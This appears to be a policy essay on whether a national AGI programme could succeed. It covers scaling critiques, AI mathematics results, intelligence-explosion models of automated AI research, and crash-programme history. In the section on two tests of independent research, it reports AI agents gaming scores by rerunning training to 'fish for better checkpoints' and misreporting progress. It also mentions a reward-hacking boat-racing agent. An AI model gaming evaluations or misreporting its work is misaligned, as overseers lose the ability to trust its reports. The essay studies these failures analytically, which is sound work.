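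Developers have found ways around the limitation. An agent can keep notes and read them before the next task, or search an archive of earlier work, and developers release more recently trained models every few months. Notes work well for facts and decisions but probably less well for skills, just as written instructions for riding a bicycle do not help a beginner much.

These workarounds have weakened the argument. Models now finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which would be difficult if frozen parameters were as serious a handicap as critics supposed. It is much less certain that notes are enough for a job that lasts a year, because tests of long tasks rarely go beyond a few days. Frozen parameters might be more of an inconvenience than a barrier for a national programme, since it could regularly retrain its models on records of its own work.

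### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has been the most prominent critic of language models from within the industry. In early 2025 he told AFP that making them bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change and what effect an action will have. An agent with such a model could simulate several plans before acting, as people do.

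Text is a poor source for such a model, in his view, and predicting raw video is wasteful. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a tree in the wind has to guess the movement of each leaf, which is nearly impossible and usually irrelevant. LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It works in three steps:

1. One part of the network converts what the system sees into a compressed description that keeps the important features and drops the rest.
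2. Another part predicts the compressed description of what comes next, or of what is missing.
3. Training reduces the error between the predicted description and the real one, so the system never has to reproduce the pixels.

Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 could move particular objects on command without having seen them before. This is encouraging, but moving objects on command is much simpler than running a kitchen.

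William Marcellino, a researcher at the think tank RAND, makes the same complaint about language models with a more everyday example. In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), he says that they have learned that "knife", "sharp" and "cut" go together but have no model of why anyone would panic at seeing a three-year-old with a knife. The example is unconvincing, because language models have been able to explain the danger for years. If someone can explain it, predict what will happen and suggest what to do, it is not obvious what else the missing model would add.

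Experiments on the internal workings of language models have given mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, and that it used this representation to predict moves. So a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can build a model of the world the sequence describes, at least when that world is as simple as a board game.

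In a later experiment, models trained on taxi routes in New York gave almost perfect directions, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it contained impossible streets. Closing 1% of the real streets, which forced detours, cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

AAAI's chapter on embodied AI gives a reason to expect this. An agent that only watches or reads learns mostly which things occur together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. According to the chapter, embodiment is sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning causes, and there is no intrinsic obstacle to building capable robots.

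LeCun's argument therefore holds up best for physical work. Models that can write difficult software still cannot clean an arbitrary house, repair its boiler and look after a toddler. The argument is now much weaker as a claim that predicting text can never produce a model of the world. How much the gap in physical work matters depends on the definition of AGI. The Commission wants superiority in "all cognitive domains", which arguably includes planning physical actions. RAND Europe (2025) requires only that systems match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work, and a programme could meet that standard without building a good robot.

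### Unfamiliar problems and unreliable answers

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail when a problem differs from their training data. In one of his first demonstrations, which he described in an interview with Communications of the ACM, he trained a small network to repeat whatever number it received, using only even numbers written in binary. It could repeat even numbers it had not seen before but failed on odd ones.

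The network was trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, so it learned to give 0 as the last digit whatever the input. Given 7 (111), it would answer 6 (110). A person would have understood the task as "copy the number", but the network's rule worked just as well on every training example. Marcus concluded that such networks are good at interpolating between known cases and bad at extrapolating beyond them.

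In the same interview he cited *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by six researchers at Apple, as evidence that the problem persists in modern models. The paper tested models on school-level arithmetic problems with small changes. In one, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, but several models subtracted five. Adding irrelevant details like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

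Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise AAAI's study, told Live Science that the problem lies in using large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers. In Go, for example, a group is any set of connected stones of one colour. A programmer can define this in a few lines of code: start with one stone, add its neighbours of the same colour, and repeat until none are left. A circuit with a fixed number of layers cannot repeat a step as often as necessary, so it has to learn many separate patterns and will miss some. Russell thinks this is why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs once they know what kind of position the programs misjudge.

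Reasoning models have partly overcome this limitation. One pass through the network still has a fixed number of steps, but each token the model writes becomes an input to the next pass. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers has made 10,000 passes and can repeat a step as often as necessary, within the length of text it can handle. It can also write and run a short program that does the repetition perfectly. Some of the survey's respondents also told Live Science that progress had stalled, noting that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, had not yet appeared.

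François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules change from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising answers helps very little.

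| Version | Released | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | OpenAI's o3: 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Reasoning models: single digits | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models: below 1% | |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Models' low scores at its launch are not strong evidence of a permanent limit, because their scores on the first two versions also started very low. Models took about five years to do well on the first version and less than one on the second.

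Chollet regarded o3's result as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, though he did not think it was AGI. His claim that language models cannot adapt is now much weaker, but his test for AGI still stands. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A national programme could reasonably use this test to decide when it has reached AGI, since the Commission did not provide one.

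Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. Marcellino calls models "powerful but brittle", noting that one capable of winning gold in a mathematics competition may also claim that a person can be in two places at once by joining a video call. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the company Cognition that grades changes to software by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so it would be unreasonable to expect 100%. But a programme that put such a model in charge of important software would still need people to check all of its work, because they would not know in advance which changes to reject.

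### New ideas

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, argues that language models alone cannot generate truly new ideas and that developers have to combine them with a symbolic procedure. He told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net. More data and parameters make the mesh finer, but there are always holes in it. In his view, a model can only recombine what it already holds because its parameters and structure are fixed after training. People keep revising their network of concepts, which may be how they came up with ideas such as number and entropy.

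His company's demonstration shows how hard this is to test. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice with scales like those of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, which produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing work on such lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new idea.

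Mathematics is a better test, because specialists know which problems are open and can check a proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that involve up to three variables each. The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Researchers had found methods that take roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 400 billion for 100 variables. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least *c*ⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* greater than 1, and computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems are also hard.

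In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. Human researchers produced simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The number of steps still rises quickly with *n*, but more slowly than the hypothesis allowed.

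AI proved the Riemann hypothesis a month later. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and generations of very able people had failed to solve it.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot have new ideas, at least as most people would understand it. The models could not have copied the proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the training data would have favoured the wrong answer, since papers routinely assumed that the hypothesis was true. The proofs could still be called recombinations of existing mathematics, but so could most of what human mathematicians do, and recombinations of this quality in physics or medicine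 would be valuable to a national programme.

Cao may deserve some credit for his remedy. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of an argument by strict rules, is the kind of symbolic procedure he has in mind. OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that Lean could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, present such combinations as an alternative to ever larger models. In practice the two approaches seem to work well together, because the checker catches errors and the large model supplies most of the ideas.

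The mathematical results are limited evidence. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on only 9% of them, though with little more than a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes searches for elliptic curves with unusually many rational solutions. AI helped break the record several times, but it used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

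Mathematicians had also posed all these problems in advance, and a proof is either right or wrong. Choosing a question worth asking, or inventing a concept that proves useful 20 years later, is a different kind of achievement and harder to measure. METR's disappointing experience with tests designed by models suggests that models are still weaker at this kind of work. Nobody has shown that this weakness is permanent, and after 2026 the burden of proof has shifted towards those who say it is.

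### Spreading the bets

RAND's 2025 report, *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, argues against relying on ever larger language models. According to the summary in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), RAND's reasons are that the models give wrong answers confidently, recite memorised answers and make mistakes when someone rephrases a simple problem, that good training text is finite, and that the energy is expensive. RAND recommended that the United States fund a portfolio of approaches in its competition with China, including neural networks with the laws of physics built in and computers modelled on the brain.

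The 2026 results have weakened the point about memorised answers, but the recommendation still makes sense as long as there is a fair chance that language models will fall short and the alternatives are cheap. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that Francesca Rossi, who led AAAI's study, also wants researchers to integrate different approaches instead of only making models bigger. In September 2026, *Import AI 473* described a newer RAND paper with similar advice (Clark, 2026). Since nobody knows which route to superintelligence will work, the paper recommends that the government spend money now to keep its options open.

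Investors are already paying for some of the alternatives, according to Transformer:

- AMI Labs, LeCun's start-up, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, without any plans to generate revenue.
- World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion for world models at a reported valuation of $5 billion.
- Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April 2026. Its founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and wants systems to learn from their own experience without imitating human data at all.

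Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which drew on human expertise. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a day. Most problems a government cares about have none of these advantages.

World models are at an early stage too. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, compares the general-purpose ones to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic scenes that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes, and the agent can do little more than walk and jump. Although world models are proposed as an alternative to scaling, they will also have to be scaled up to improve. They will need much more data, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks, and start-ups are paying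 people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

Agents that learn only from rewards could also be more dangerous than language models. A language model picks up something like ordinary human values from the text it learns from, and Marblestone thinks this makes it easier to turn into an honest and helpful system. An agent that learns only from rewards lacks this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents learned to drive in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. Similar behavior in an agent that managed a hospital could harm patients.

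The three start-ups have raised a little over $3 billion between them, about 0.4% of the $732 billion in Berg and Ho's budget. A national programme could therefore fund several rival methods at this level with little effect on its budget. Most of its chips would also work for these methods, because world models and reinforcement learning run on the same hardware as language models, though RAND's brain-inspired computers would need different chips. It would be harder to find enough good researchers and to persuade Congress to keep funding projects that mostly fail.

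The leading companies are hedging as well. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer design behind today's language models, to study new designs. The Google DeepMind essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists both scaling and shifts to a new paradigm among four routes from AGI to superintelligence. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. This is a well-informed guess, and his company profits if investors believe in the current methods. If he is right, there is about an even chance that a programme that spent its whole budget on one language model could not reach AGI, however large the model was.

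## Whether AI could do the missing research itself

A programme that scaled up language models but fell short of AGI might still produce systems that could find what was missing. Many objections to scaling would then lose their force, because the largest model would only have to be good at AI research. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and it has probably sped up Anthropic's research. But when researchers asked AI agents to invent a training method or answer an open research question on their own, the agents did badly.

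### The feedback loop

*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, quotes the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies gain when investors expect rapid progress, though the paper calls for more outside scrutiny of them.

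The loop works like this:

1. A developer sets its current models to work on AI research. They propose changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments and report the results.
2. The developer keeps the changes that help. Some make models cheaper to train or run, and others make them more capable.
3. It uses the improved methods to train a new model or update the old one.
4. The better model takes over the research. The same chips now supply more or better research labour, so the next round goes faster, unless the remaining improvements have become much harder to find.

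Better chips would help too, but they take years to design and manufacture, whereas a developer can use improved software almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software.

AI could provide a far larger research workforce than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. By one estimate, OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses around 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models do.

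### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Chan and colleagues model the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

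Once AI does all the research, labour (E) grows in proportion to software quality (A), because doubling a model's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

Chan and colleagues take their values from work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

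These inputs are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of r may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same period and some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips.

The value of λ is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate each other's work. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months. The equation also breaks down eventually, since the original values imply infinitely many doublings within about 19 months.

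The equation leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the tightest limit. The five best-equipped developers together probably had fewer than 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Twenty million automated researchers at one of them would have had less than half a chip each for experiments, even if running the researchers themselves had needed no chips at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that takes this into account:

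software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With the same chips, ten times as much labour would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about 13 times as fast.

Even this may be too optimistic if experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion in that case. Nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow in this way. Some faults appear only in very large models, which suggests that small experiments can mislead. But Hoffmann and colleagues used small models to work out how to train a much larger one.

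A large training run can also last three months or more, over twice the five weeks in which the accelerated loop is supposed to deliver a year's progress. Developers would have to keep improving an existing model or find ways to train new ones much faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without meeting that condition.

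*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation of other tasks advances fast enough.

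### Whether the loop has started

Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The best outside evidence on whether this has sped up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives more detail.

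Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labour. Training compute also drives progress, so software progress would have to be perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

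Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test would have good reason to buy more chips to test them. If Anthropic bought chips in proportion to the new ideas, AI's own share of the acceleration would fall below half. Anthropic has not published the figures, so this is an inference about what it probably did. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

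Doubling the pace of research is a large effect, but it does not show that research will keep accelerating, because AI could double the pace once even with r below 1, and the gain would then fade. Chan and colleagues think that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though they expect newer systems are getting close.

Their forecast is more cautious than their title might suggest. They write that "tentative extrapolations" point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously". The arithmetic is reasonable. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in May 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 130.8 days, as METR estimated in January, it would reach nearly 800 hours by mid-2028, or four to five months of full-time work.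 But a model with that horizon would succeed on tasks of that length only half the time, and most of METR's tasks are far tidier than a research project.

### The objection that no one knows how

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues reject this whole line of argument in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (November 2026), and call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They argue that Chan and colleagues never specify how AI research must progress to produce superhuman AI. Progress depends on model design, hardware, data and training environments, and any of these could hold it up. It may also require conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, such as in cognitive science. They say no one can give a precise route to AGI, because otherwise someone would have built it already. In their view, the ability to write and debug code is hardly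 enough to produce AGI, and there is little reason to think machines will know how to build something smarter than themselves if the people who made them do not.

Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate the forecast they criticize. They say Chan's team predicts full automation of AI research by 2028, but the team's paper gives that year only for projects lasting months and treats full automation as a serious possibility. Some of the bottlenecks Hattiangadi and colleagues cite also appear in the team's list of things that could slow the loop.

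Their point about missing concepts is better. The equation assumes that discovery gets steadily harder, and Ho and Whitfill fitted it to years in which researchers kept finding improvements. No estimate of r rules out the possibility that a problem requires a new concept, and that the field might make no progress on it until someone thinks of that concept, however many researchers are working on the problem.

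But this does not show that the expectation is baseless. If nobody knows how to build AGI, we should be uncertain about when or whether anyone will, and Hattiangadi and colleagues do call the claim "highly uncertain" at one point. They then conclude that the probability of disaster, which depends on AGI arriving soon, must be "vanishingly slim". That conclusion requires evidence that AGI is far away, and not knowing how to build it provides none. The same argument would have ruled out most inventions a year before they happened. Machines can also solve problems that their makers cannot. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat top professionals at Go, which none of its builders could have done.

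They are right that writing code is not enough. A researcher must also decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Three experiments in 2026 directly tested AI on parts of this work.

### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to measure research judgement separately from programming. The model under test never writes experimental code. It describes each experiment to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The first model then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours have passed.

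The benchmark has eight tasks, which include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Twenty-four experts, who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted them under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the standard. Twenty models each made six attempts at every task, except for two models that refused one of the tasks.

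Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert. That is roughly like taking 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

The efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn say that if this continued, one existing forecast of superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are improving faster at reaching a good answer efficiently than at finding a better one, and a search for ideas that people have missed depends mostly on finding better answers.

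### Two tests of independent research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a new technique for improving a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human technique that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

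Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still could not match its result, so the models also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

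Both models also misreported their work. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made luck look like progress. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check such work closely, and a company with a few thousand researchers could not check the output of 20 million automated ones. An automated checker would help only if it were more honest than the agents it checked.

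Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the target score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days to find an answer and write a paper, with $3,000 of credits for using AI models and further credits for chips. The original researchers then graded the results.

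They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated one of the projects with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

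Two papers make a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had also been prominent sceptics since *AI scaling myths*. The study is still better evidence than AI-written papers that get through peer review, which Chan and colleagues cite as an early success, because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances. When NeurIPS ran its own review process twice, it found that about half of its accepted papers would have been rejected the second time.

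### Why the results point different ways

| | Jaffe and Sherburn | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A defined problem | A strong method to beat | An open question |
| Feedback | A score for each submission | Scores from training runs | Comments from AI reviewers |
| Standard | Best expert attempt with the same resources | A successful human technique | Acceptance at a leading conference |
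| Result | 2.3 times as efficient | 15% and 2% of the gain | Two rejections |

Differences between the models explain some of this. Opus 5.5 came out about three months after Fable 5, long enough for efficiency to double on TasteVal's trend. But even with half Opus 5.5's efficiency, Fable 5 would be roughly level with the best expert, so its failure in Epoch AI's test must have other causes.

The two tests measured the models against very different standards. TasteVal compared them with experts who had the same 40 hours of chip time. In Epoch AI's test, they competed with a technique that was worth publishing, and most human attempts to invent one presumably fail. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same 3,000 hours and see how many matched the published technique.

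Feedback seems to matter most. A model that gets a reliable score for each attempt can make steady progress without first identifying the right approach. Without a score, it has to detect when a line of research is unproductive, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do. Epoch AI's test shows that a score is not enough, because a model can exploit random variation in it.

This suggests that AI could help with some of the gaps in language models sooner than others. Researchers can easily score a method for learning from less data by training a small model on a fixed amount of text and measuring how well it predicts. The gap that Sutskever emphasises is therefore a promising target, although a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Learning on the job for a year and exercising good judgement in diplomacy are much harder to score quickly, so automated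 researchers might make little progress on them.

### What this means for a national effort

If the loop works, computing power becomes more valuable. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. By Tadepalli's formula, that would roughly double the speed of software progress if research labour stayed the same. With full automation, the extra chips could run more automated researchers as well as more experiments, and progress would be four to five times as fast. Most of the chips should then go to research rather than to a single enormous training run.

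Timing would matter more too. A six-month lead is modest when progress is steady, but it could equal several years of progress at today's pace if the leader's research were ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues' extrapolation has AI completing months-long projects in mid-2028. A programme that Congress funded from 2027 to 2029 would not have all its chips until about 18 months after that, and a company could get there first. This favours using existing chips over waiting for new ones, and it makes delays in building power plants and factories more serious.

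If the loop fades, money spent on scale alone is at greater risk. Suppose Hassabis is right that there is an even chance a big idea is missing. If AI had a 50% chance of finding it in time, the programme would have a 25% risk of failing for lack of it. If AI could not help, that risk would be 50% unless people found the idea themselves, and the programme would need to spend far more on human researchers and rival methods.

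Congress could learn more about which case it faces before it commits hundreds of billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues, who do not recommend a race, want companies to report how far they have automated their research and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers. These reports would allow better estimates of r. They also want governments to prepare ways to slow or pause automated research if it becomes dangerous. More tests like those of Epoch AI and of Kirgis and colleagues would also help. Even at $100,000 each, a thousand tests would cost $100 million, about 0.01% of Berg and Ho's $732 billion, though it would be hard to find enough experts to grade them.

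## What earlier crash programmes show

The Manhattan Project produced two types of atomic bomb in three years, and Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Governments that tried to build intelligent machines have done much worse. Japan and the United States each spent about ten years on such a programme from the early 1980s, and both fell well short of their goals. The engineers behind the bomb and the Moon landing knew roughly what they had to build, and anyone could see whether they had built it, but neither would be true of a national AGI effort.

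Politicians mostly cite the crash programmes that succeeded. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of other analogies for AI. She notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

### What the bomb and the Moon landing had in common

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | National AGI effort |
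|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Nuclear fission, known since 1938 | Mechanics, known for centuries | No accepted theory of intelligence |
| Test of success | An explosion | A landing and a safe return | No agreed test |
| Main customer | The US Army | NASA | Businesses and consumers |
| Scarce inputs | Mostly under government control | Mostly paid for by government | Chips from foreign factories, researchers at private companies |
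| Secrecy | Strict | Limited | Hard to keep |
| Commercial rivals | None | None | Several, some with larger budgets |

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina point out that by 1942 physicists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear research. The project needed very little new nuclear physics, and most of its $2 billion went on engineering problems, such as separating the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Writing in 2019, Martin and Halina saw no comparable understanding of either machine or animal intelligence, which would make a crash programme a much riskier investment.

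In *Laughable Madness*, Kristinn Thórisson of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines objects more strongly, comparing the Commission's proposal to a crash programme for making gold in the 1100s. Alchemists had impressive tools but no theory of matter, so they could not have known that their methods would never work. He calls today's AI "theory-free". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because alchemists never made gold, whereas AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. Engineers have also built useful machines before anyone had a theory to explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a hundred years before physicists worked out thermodynamics.

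Nuclear scientists also faced open questions. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission only in 1938, and by accident, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Manhattan Project* (2017). When the Army took charge in 1942, nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nobody knew the best way to separate uranium either, so the Army built plants for three methods, as well as reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from the reactors would react too early in the bomb they had designed for it, and the Los Alamos laboratory switched most of its effort to another design. The project could cope with this setback because it was already pursuing several routes at once.

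But the physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium they needed. In 1941 a British committee estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium, five or six times the estimate, but the estimate was close enough to start planning factories. Nobody can estimate the computing power needed for AGI nearly as accurately, and many critics think no amount would be enough.

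Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* argues that a crash programme's success depends partly on the problem's "surface area", meaning how easily many people can work on parts of it at once. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had divided the problem into parts that engineers could solve. Scientists had done so by 1942, a stage Levin and Maas call a runway. In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached that stage, partly because almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI and none had raised even a few billion dollars a year.

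Investors now provide hundreds of billions, but this is weaker evidence of a runway than it looks, because much of the money pays for products that can earn revenue well short of AGI. Levin and Maas also allow that there may never be a runway. If AGI depends on one last idea that works on existing computers, a huge programme would achieve little before someone had the idea and would be unnecessary afterwards.

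### Scarce inputs, secrecy and rivals

For the Manhattan Project, the Army bought much of its uranium ore from a single Belgian company and borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when copper for its magnets was scarce. Leading physicists, many of them refugees from Europe, joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. An AGI programme would need chips from factories abroad and researchers who already work for competing companies. Martin and Halina doubt that people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI would accept taking experts from their jobs and isolating them in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy, as the original required.

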